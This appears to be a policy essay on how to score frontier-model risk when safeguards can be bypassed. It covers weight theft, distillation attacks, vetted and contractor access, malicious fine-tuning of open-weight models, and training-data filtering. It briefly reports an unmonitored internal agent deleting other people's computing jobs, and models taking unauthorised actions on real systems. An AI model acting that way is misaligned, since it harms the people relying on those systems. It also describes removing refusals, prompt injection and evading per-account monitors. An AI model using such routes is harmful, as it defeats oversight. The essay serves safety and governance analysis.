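The jailbreak behind the June order happened on Anthropic's own service, where the company could study the traffic and retrain its filters. Some people can reach a model's dangerous abilities without bypassing those filters. A thief may copy the weights, a vetted customer may have a version with some safeguards lifted, and a developer's staff may use models that nobody else can.

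### What a thief gets

A thief who copies the weights leaves the classifiers and monitoring behind and could train away the model's refusals about as easily as Bowen and colleagues did with Llama.

Besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which they might work out from the weights, according to RAND (2024). RAND estimated that running a leading model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process). At that rate, a billion tokens would cost less than $5,000, whereas GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. Current models cost more to run, but even at the price Anthropic set for Fable 5's output in June 2026, $50 per million tokens, a billion tokens would cost $50,000.

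A developer that learns of a jailbreak can patch it, close accounts or withdraw the product, but none of these measures affects a stolen copy. A thief could keep producing exploits as fast as someone with a universal jailbreak. A stolen model becomes somewhat less useful for cyberattacks as defenders use newer models to find and fix flaws. It would probably stay useful for weapons much longer, because defences against disease improve more slowly than software defences.

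For theft, the score that matters is the one with safeguards off. OpenAI's first framework tied the security of the weights to that score.

RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Neither leak shows what would happen if a state tried to break into a well-guarded company. A spy service that had copied a model would also have strong reason to keep it secret, so the short list of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

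### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and security staff at leading AI companies. Its study identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study. RAND then defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop.

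*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, summarises what the company says about its current standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic designed ASL-3 to resist criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and governments that can chain together previously unknown software flaws. The last column of the table matches that description to RAND's levels, though only a rough match is possible.

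| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Does ASL-3 aim to stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Yes |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Yes |
| 3 | Organised criminals and insiders | Criminals yes, sophisticated insiders no |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Largely no |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No |

The controls include two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how much data can leave the network. The data limits work because the files are so large that copying them slowly gives the company a long time to notice. RAND assumed that a leading model's weights take up terabytes. A thief who could move 10 gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm would need 200 days to copy two terabytes, or 50 days if the thief could first compress the weights to a quarter of their size. Anthropic lists ten such controls,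 but it redacted its caveats on six of them from the public report without identifying which six.

Outsiders have little evidence for comparing companies' security. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing security level 2 and moving to level 3, and that a few might be starting on parts of level 4, but stressed that companies do not publish this information. Anthropic said in August that no leading developer, itself included, could keep out the most capable states. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the SL5 Task Force is building prototypes to turn level 5 into a standard that companies could adopt. It also describes company security teams as trying not to slow development.

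Anthropic thinks a model over its CB-2 weapons threshold would probably need security near level 4, and Mythos 5 was already close to that threshold. The company would need to raise its security by at least one level to protect such a model, and its next model may cross the threshold before it does.

### Theft by a state

In the June system card, Anthropic wrote that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. But it did not think such states were prioritising these attempts, or that the risk was higher than for other models on general sale. It added that it was still developing its protections.

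The qualification is about what states want and how Anthropic compares with its competitors, neither of which makes the weights harder to steal. A state can change its priorities faster than a company can rebuild its data centres, and the comparison with competitors is little reassurance if their security is also weak. Anthropic gave no figure for "significant chance", which could mean 10% or 60%.

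The company had promised to discuss this risk further in its next risk report. The August report kept the rating for novel weapons at "low" with substantial uncertainty, and still excluded the most capable states from the attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop. Mowshowitz thought this was inadequate given how capable Anthropic's unreleased models had become. The summary of weapons risks in September's card for Mythos 5.1 lists security against theft among the protections but does not repeat the June warning, though that omission doesn't show that the danger has passed.

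Anthropic expects theft of model weights to become harder to prevent, because it keeps adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies and because attackers get better tools as models improve. It also expects stricter customer checks and better defences on its products to make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive. So a developer that improves its score with safeguards on may give some attackers a stronger reason to steal the model.

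The danger also grows with the number of developers. Suppose five companies hold models that would cross the weapons line without safeguards, and each has an independent 5% chance of losing its weights in a given year. These figures are invented, since nobody has published real ones. The chance of at least one theft is:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

One theft is enough to put the ability in the wrong hands, so a very secure company gains little if its rivals are careless.

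This creates a problem for the staged halt trigger, which lets a developer continue with a dangerous model as long as its safeguards and security hold. A company with good security might pass a test that simulates an attack by a criminal gang, but by Anthropic's account every developer would fail one that simulates a leading intelligence service at full effort. Under the second test, any model over the ability threshold would trigger a halt, just as it would if scored with safeguards off. Anyone drafting such an agreement would have to decide whether it should protect against the most capable states, and that choice could matter more than how the safeguards perform.

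### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, does not require a break-in. Developers legitimately distill their own models. Anthropic uses the term "distillation attack" for copying that evades its access controls and breaks its rules.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a June letter in which Anthropic accused the Chinese technology group Alibaba of generating over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company.

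That works out at about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, no more than a busy programmer might send. A monitor that checked one account at a time could easily miss the campaign. The campaign ended four days before Fable 5 went on sale, so it presumably copied weaker models. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in *Fortune* that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation on this scale.

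The copy contains none of the original's weights. It learns the skills shown in the original's answers, usually imperfectly. It does not come with the original's classifiers, monitoring or account checks, and it learns to refuse only if its maker leaves refusals in the training material. Anthropic is concerned that somebody could then release a nearly equivalent model without suitable safeguards.

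Unlike with theft, safeguards on the original model help here. If Fable 5 hands biology questions to a weaker model, the copier collects the weaker model's answers. But a copied model can also gain dangerous skills from harmless-looking work, since learning to program well also makes a model better at hacking. Anthropic tested its defences by training models on real transcripts of Claude's work and measuring how much they improved. With the defences on, the gains in agentic coding and cyberattacks clearly shrank, which implies that unprotected transcripts passed on some cyber ability. The results for biology were mixed.

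The defences hide much of the model's reasoning. Customers see a summary, and a small model paraphrases many of the remarks Fable 5 makes between actions. This leaves a copier with less of the detail that makes a transcript good training material. As of mid-July, Anthropic used the paraphrasing only on Fable 5 and did not consider it very robust against deliberate attempts to get round it. The company counts an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement, so a campaign could do damage at a small fraction of the size Anthropic alleged in June.

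A distilled copy is a new model, so a regulator would have to test it separately. The original's score, with or without safeguards, would be only a rough guide to the copy's.

A rival might also take a developer's techniques and use them to train its own model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's study of weights, reports that better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are also in its documents, messages and employees' heads, and an employee can reveal one in conversation. Guarding the weights therefore delays other people from building an equally dangerous model, but perhaps not by much.

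### Vetted customers

Anthropic, like OpenAI and xAI, has given some customers access the public did not have, starting with Project Glasswing and the planned programme for biologists. It began to organise this access through verification programmes with Mythos 5.1 in September.

By September, people could therefore reach the weights of Mythos 5.1 in several ways.

| Route | Who could use it | What limited misuse |
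|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | The public | Classifiers in all high-risk areas, and monitoring |
| Mythos 5.1 for life sciences | Verified people and organisations | Vetting and monitoring, with some biology safeguards lifted |
| Mythos 5.1 for cybersecurity (planned) | Verified people and organisations | Vetting and monitoring, with some cyber safeguards lifted |
| Claude Security | All customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan | The tool only scans code and suggests fixes for a person to review |

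Anthropic did not vet users of Claude Security as it did for the other Mythos routes, and relied instead on the tool's narrow scope. A customer can ask it to look for flaws, but cannot hold an open conversation with the model about how to exploit them.

Vetting establishes who a customer is and what they plan to do, but attackers can steal an honest customer's account. Anthropic has seen intruders use stolen accounts or access keys against the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these intruders only by looking at many requests together. Anthropic gives this as one reason for keeping 30 days of traffic from its most capable models, including traffic from vetted partners.

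An intruder might also plant instructions in a web page or document that a vetted user's AI agent then reads and obeys. Anthropic thinks it is extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a biological weapon this way. It reasons that hijacking agents for free computing would already be profitable, yet no large scheme of that kind seems to have succeeded. This is decent evidence about criminals who want a steady supply of free AI, but weaker evidence about a state that needs to hijack one agent once and will spend whatever it takes.

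### Contractors and staff

Anthropic's worst known access-control failures involved contractors. In April 2026, workers at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an access key. The key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of discovering the breach and reported that nobody had reached the models' weights.

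The other failure was much larger. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic from the contractors who rate Claude's answers. This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people were involved, and only the contracting companies had vetted them. A setting that marked their traffic as internal had switched off both the classifiers and the record of what they would have flagged, so nobody noticed for eleven months.

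Anthropic later had another model search the stored conversations. It flagged 62 that were not authorised testing, and the company found no sign of worrying misuse in them. Anthropic also argued that an attacker would need weeks of help, not a few exchanges. Mowshowitz was less sure, because a group stuck on a single problem might need only one good answer. The contractors averaged more than 2,600 exchanges each, so some could have had weeks of help anyway.

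The discovery led Anthropic to conclude in August that its February rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons should have been "low" rather than "very low". The February rating was scored with safeguards on, and it was wrong because the company believed a safeguard was running when it was not. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the mistake. An inspector who tested only the public product would not have found it, because the filters there were working.

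Staff often have access to the most capable models. The August report disclosed Model 2, which Anthropic uses heavily for its own work. The company described it as one of many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On a test of diagnosing real technical problems from Anthropic's past, Model 2 succeeded 62.8% of the time, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

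Anthropic reviewed the risks before it gave staff wide access to Model 2, and first gave access to a limited group in places with better controls. But the review was much shorter than a public-release review, and its evidence came largely from earlier versions of the model. Mowshowitz thought it might make more sense to do the main review at this stage, since wide use inside the company could be more dangerous than public release.

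The company also monitors its staff's AI agents, though unevenly. One automated monitor checks all the written reasoning from the most common agent tools. A second, more thorough monitor covers a quarter of the potentially consequential actions by coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other traffic. Researchers review about 50 of the most worrying cases a week by hand. An agent that was not monitored this way once deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic noticed because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

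A red line scored on the product customers use would not apply to Model 2, because it has no customers. A company could comply indefinitely by releasing nothing, while its staff used a model that could do everything the red line was meant to rule out. The Beijing statement's wording on developed systems seems meant to prevent this.

### Scoring each version

Defenders of scoring with safeguards on would score each version of a model together with the people who have access to it. Vetting, logging and limits on the number of users are safeguards too, so a version with no filters might score well if only a few trustworthy people can use it.

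A rough calculation shows how this could work. Let n be the number of people with access to a version, q the share of them who would misuse it or lose their account to somebody who would, and b the share of those attempts that get past the remaining safeguards. Then:

expected number of successful misusers = n × q × b

Suppose, using invented rates, that a public product has 10 million users, 1 in 100,000 of them is dangerous, and its filters stop 95% of those. Five dangerous users succeed. If a version with no filters has 1,000 vetted users, of whom 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, the expected number who succeed is 0.1, so the unfiltered version is 50 times safer on this measure. But if 50,000 people get the unfiltered version, as happened with Anthropic's contractors, the expected number rises to five, the same as for the public product.

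The reply is good but incomplete, because q is hard to estimate. It explains why giving Mythos 5 to a few defenders need not be reckless, and why the risk gradually changes as more of them get access, even if the model stays the same. But spies and criminals will focus on the people with the best access, so a short list of users may contain a larger share of compromised accounts than the general public does. For a weapon that could kill millions, even a q of 0.1 may be too high.

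The calculation also leaves out theft, which customer vetting does not prevent. It counts only people who misuse a model, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that models being tested with their cyber safeguards off took unauthorised actions on real computer systems that year.

An agreement that scored every version would need a complete list of versions, showing who can use each one and which safeguards are on. Anthropic did not have an accurate list for eleven months, though it had no obvious reason to mislead itself. Inspectors should check the list by sending harmless test requests through every access route, including those for contractors and staff, to see whether they trigger the filters as they should. This would probably have revealed on the first day that the contractors' route had no classifiers.

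## Models whose weights are public

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them without having to steal them. They can then run the model on their own or rented computers, with any surrounding software they choose. The developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but each user decides whether to switch it on.

Models with public weights usually come with refusal training, but users can train it away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so many users don't have to do this themselves. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, made such a version of the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

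One test asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI released scored 0 because it refused to answer. After extra training, it scored above 20%, which is OpenAI's rough estimate of how human experts would score. The score of 0 therefore applies only when people use the model without modifying it.

The scores with safeguards on and off are therefore nearly the same, though a gap remains for people who lack the skill or hardware to run a model without safeguards. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Many people will use a model this large through a hosting company, which can add its own filters, but anyone who can rent enough chips can run the model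 without those filters.

Some researchers have tried to train refusals that resist tampering. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that further training consistently undoes these refusals within a few hundred steps. They had more success when the model had never learned the dangerous knowledge.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to build the most dangerous version that a capable attacker could make from the weights. Wallace and colleagues call this malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

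For biology, OpenAI researchers trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to browse the web while working on biology problems, such as finding errors in laboratory protocols. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They used OpenAI's training methods, which few attackers could have matched.

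They compared the biology results with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a helpful-only version of o3, a closed OpenAI model. The helpful-only o3 approximated what someone could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it. They compared the cyberattack results only with o3. OpenAI had already rated o3 below its High threshold in both areas.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest open model, and on further tests run with SecureBio it averaged about 3–5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. The cyber training helped very little. The altered model scored below o3 on every cyber test, and no model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. The altered model mostly failed for general reasons, such as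 wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions that the company considered before releasing the weights. The first was whether attackers could alter the model to reach High ability. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered versions fell short. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

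This goes further than an ordinary test with safeguards off. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5 shows what that model can do once it stops refusing, but OpenAI also tried to teach gpt-oss new skills. An open model needs this kind of test because anyone who downloads it can do the same. The score can be written as:

worst-case score = highest ability of any version an attacker can make with budget B

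The answer depends on B and on how good the testers are. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and their challenges included no real, previously unknown software flaws. Attackers in 2027 will also have better methods than OpenAI had in 2025, and they can apply them to the same weights. OpenAI did not give the other open models the same treatment, so its comparison errs on the side of caution and probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

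### Knowledge a model never learned

O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed documents about biology that could help with weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the main training documents. A milder version used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

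The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The models showed substantial resistance throughout, and their protection lasted more than ten times as long as that of the best earlier methods. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not weaken the protection, although it quickly defeated a rival method they tested. The researchers saw no loss of ability in the filtered models on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

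That result is encouraging, but the attack was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which comes to $170 even at $5 per chip-hour. The attacker in OpenAI's study could spend thousands of times as much. The same attack on a larger model would cost more, but the experiment does not establish how long filtering would resist a well-funded group. The models were also much weaker than leading ones, and the test used multiple-choice questions about harmless facts as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

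Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, blocked this. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

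The researchers point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model, so the model may add little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so when a model can read hundreds of papers and combine them into a plan. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives that model's limit as a million tokens, roughly 750,000 English words, so an attacker could include many papers in one prompt.

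Partial filtering may do very little. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot tried a related approach for hacking on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3 that is about 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily during this further training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. It removed both before the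 open release and kept the general programming tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect on an internal test that uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released version solved 81%, compared with 33.3% for Kimi K3, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

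The further training would have raised Kimi K3's score by 57.2 points, and removing the material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The share of tasks the model failed therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. That may slow some attackers, but a model that solves four in five of these tasks is still a capable tool for writing exploits.

Filtering did less here than in the biology experiments, probably for two reasons. Moonshot started from Kimi K3, which had already learned whatever its original training data contained about security. Hacking also draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted the model to keep.

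Kimi K3 was already close to the Beijing cyberattack line when the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it in July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, it reached step 17 on average in an attack on a simulated company network, against 28.5 for the leading US models. The agencies judged it "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had a target and a way in. The UK institute had concluded much the same about Mythos 5 a month earlier, but Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July.

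### A safeguard or a different model

Scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro with safeguards off requires deciding whether removing the security material was a safeguard. If it was, the model to score is the version that solved 90.5% of the tasks. If the removal instead produced a different model, the score with safeguards off is 81%. With a threshold of 85%, the model would cross the red line only under the first interpretation.

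One way to decide is to ask how easily someone with the weights could undo the change. A user can remove refusal training in a few hundred steps and keep the model's abilities, so the training only blocks access to what the model can already do. Teaching a model knowledge it lacks takes data, money and skill. By this standard, the strict biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* made a different model, at least for attackers with small budgets. Moonshot's change is harder to classify because its two figures don't show how much security training an attacker would need to recover the lost 9.5 points. A model that is already very good at programming might recover them quickly.

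OpenAI's method with gpt-oss makes the classification unnecessary. Testers would take the weights the developer plans to publish, spend a fixed budget on making them more dangerous, and score the result. Kimi K3.1 Pro would score 90.5% if they could get it back to that level, but if they got only to 82%, Moonshot would get credit for a change that lasts. This would also give developers a reason to filter early and thoroughly, since testers would undo superficial changes.

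The 90.5% version needs its own entry on any list of dangerous models. Moonshot trained it, and as long as the company keeps a copy, someone could steal it or an employee could misuse it. Publishing the weaker version doesn't change either risk.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days between a closed model reaching a given score and an open model matching it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177.

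Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Epoch published its estimate before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the gap may have narrowed since.

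The model at the top of Epoch's index was GLM-5.3, from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), whose chief executive signed the Beijing statement. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the underlying flaws and built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. More than 200 million people use Firefox (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). This was a controlled test, but it came closer to a real attack than Anthropic's Firefox test did.

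### A forecast, or somebody else's release

People draw opposite lessons from these lags. Some conclude that a closed model's score without safeguards forecasts what anyone will soon be able to download. If open models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, one of them should reach the level of Mythos 5 in December 2026 or January 2027. On this view, the filters on Fable 5 delayed wide access to such capabilities by about half a year, and a red line scored with those filters on would have missed the more important fact that the capabilities would soon be available without them.

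The other lesson is that regulators should apply the line to the open model when it is released. Anthropic does not decide whether Moonshot or Z.ai publishes its weights, and it seems unfair to stop one company because another may do something dangerous later. The forecast could also be wrong, since an average lag on an index does not guarantee that open models will catch up on a given skill, and an open developer may withhold a skill, as Moonshot partly did.

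The effect of a halt at the leading closed companies depends heavily on whether progress in closed models causes progress in open ones. If open developers rely on copying, the halt would slow them too. If they would make the same progress without copying, a halt that covered only closed companies would mostly let others catch up. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days in total when Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, which left little time for copying to make a large difference.

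The forecast therefore seems a better reason to prepare than to halt, unless the agreement also binds the companies that publish weights. Half a year is enough time to fix many software flaws, but probably not to develop and stockpile defences against a new biological weapon, so the case for acting on the closed model's score is stronger for weapons.

Waiting for the open model works only if the test comes before the weights are public. In July Moonshot planned a gap of up to 11 days between launching Kimi K3 as a service and publishing its weights, and in October it allowed up to 12 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The British and American institutes used the July gap to test Kimi K3's cyber abilities. Eleven days is short for a test that includes malicious fine-tuning, and an agreement could require a longer wait. Once the weights are public, a bad result can only serve as a warning, but outsiders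 can check the result more easily than with a closed model because they don't need the developer's permission. The security firm Irregular, for example, ran its own copy of Kimi K3 for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

### Each release raises the baseline

Developers of open models often reply that their release adds little marginal risk because attackers already have something similar. Moonshot made a version of this argument for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier reports that the company does not want open weights to extend the frontier of cyber ability, and that it says the model remains behind closed models that have been publicly available for at least three months. The company adds that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

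An open model can give attackers more than they could get before, even if it is less capable than a closed one. Fable 5 has filters that block exploit writing, but users of Kimi K3.1 Pro can remove every safeguard.

Moonshot's better argument is that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test by Moonshot's count. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81%, so it did not raise the best open score on that test. The version with the security material would have raised that score by 4.8 points, so the cut, though modest, determined whether Moonshot's release advanced what open models could do on the test. But two models with equal scores may not be equally dangerous, because one may be cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune.

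The marginal risk argument becomes a problem when many developers use it in turn. CAISI tested several open models on CVE-Bench, which measures how well a model exploits known flaws in web applications. The table shows the models that scored higher than every earlier open model tested.

| Open-weight model (2025) | CVE-Bench score | Rise over previous best |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | – |
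| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 6.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 8.3 |

A rule that allowed any release within 10 points of the previous best would have approved all of these, and the best open score would still have nearly doubled within a year. Wallace and colleagues warned about this in their gpt-oss study and wanted developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of small increases in open models' capabilities would not add up to a dangerous level of risk.

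A red line at a fixed level would stop the series of small steps, but it is harder to justify once somebody has crossed it. If a dangerous model is already on thousands of computers, blocking an equally capable one prevents little harm and penalises the developer that waited. The line prevents the most harm when it blocks the first model to reach it, so regulators should ignore how small a step that release is.

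### Who can still stop a release

Stephen Casper, who co-led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, also co-wrote the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work backwards to the causes. Casper and his co-authors examine how particular mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack, and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one may happen.

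They include distributors, which matters for open weights because the developer isn't the only one who decides what people can get. Sites that host models for download could reject a model that failed a test with malicious fine-tuning, or take down versions with the refusals removed. Companies that rent out open models could keep filters on them. A red line scored only on the developer's service would miss these choices, and so would one scored only on the original weights, since somebody else may publish a more dangerous version months later.

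These measures would make dangerous versions harder to find, which may be enough to stop a careless amateur. They would do much less against determined people who already have copies. In June Anthropic could cut off every customer's access to Fable 5 in one evening. If a government had ordered Moonshot to do the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after its weights came out, the company could have closed its own service and deleted its download page, but anyone who already had the file could have kept using it.
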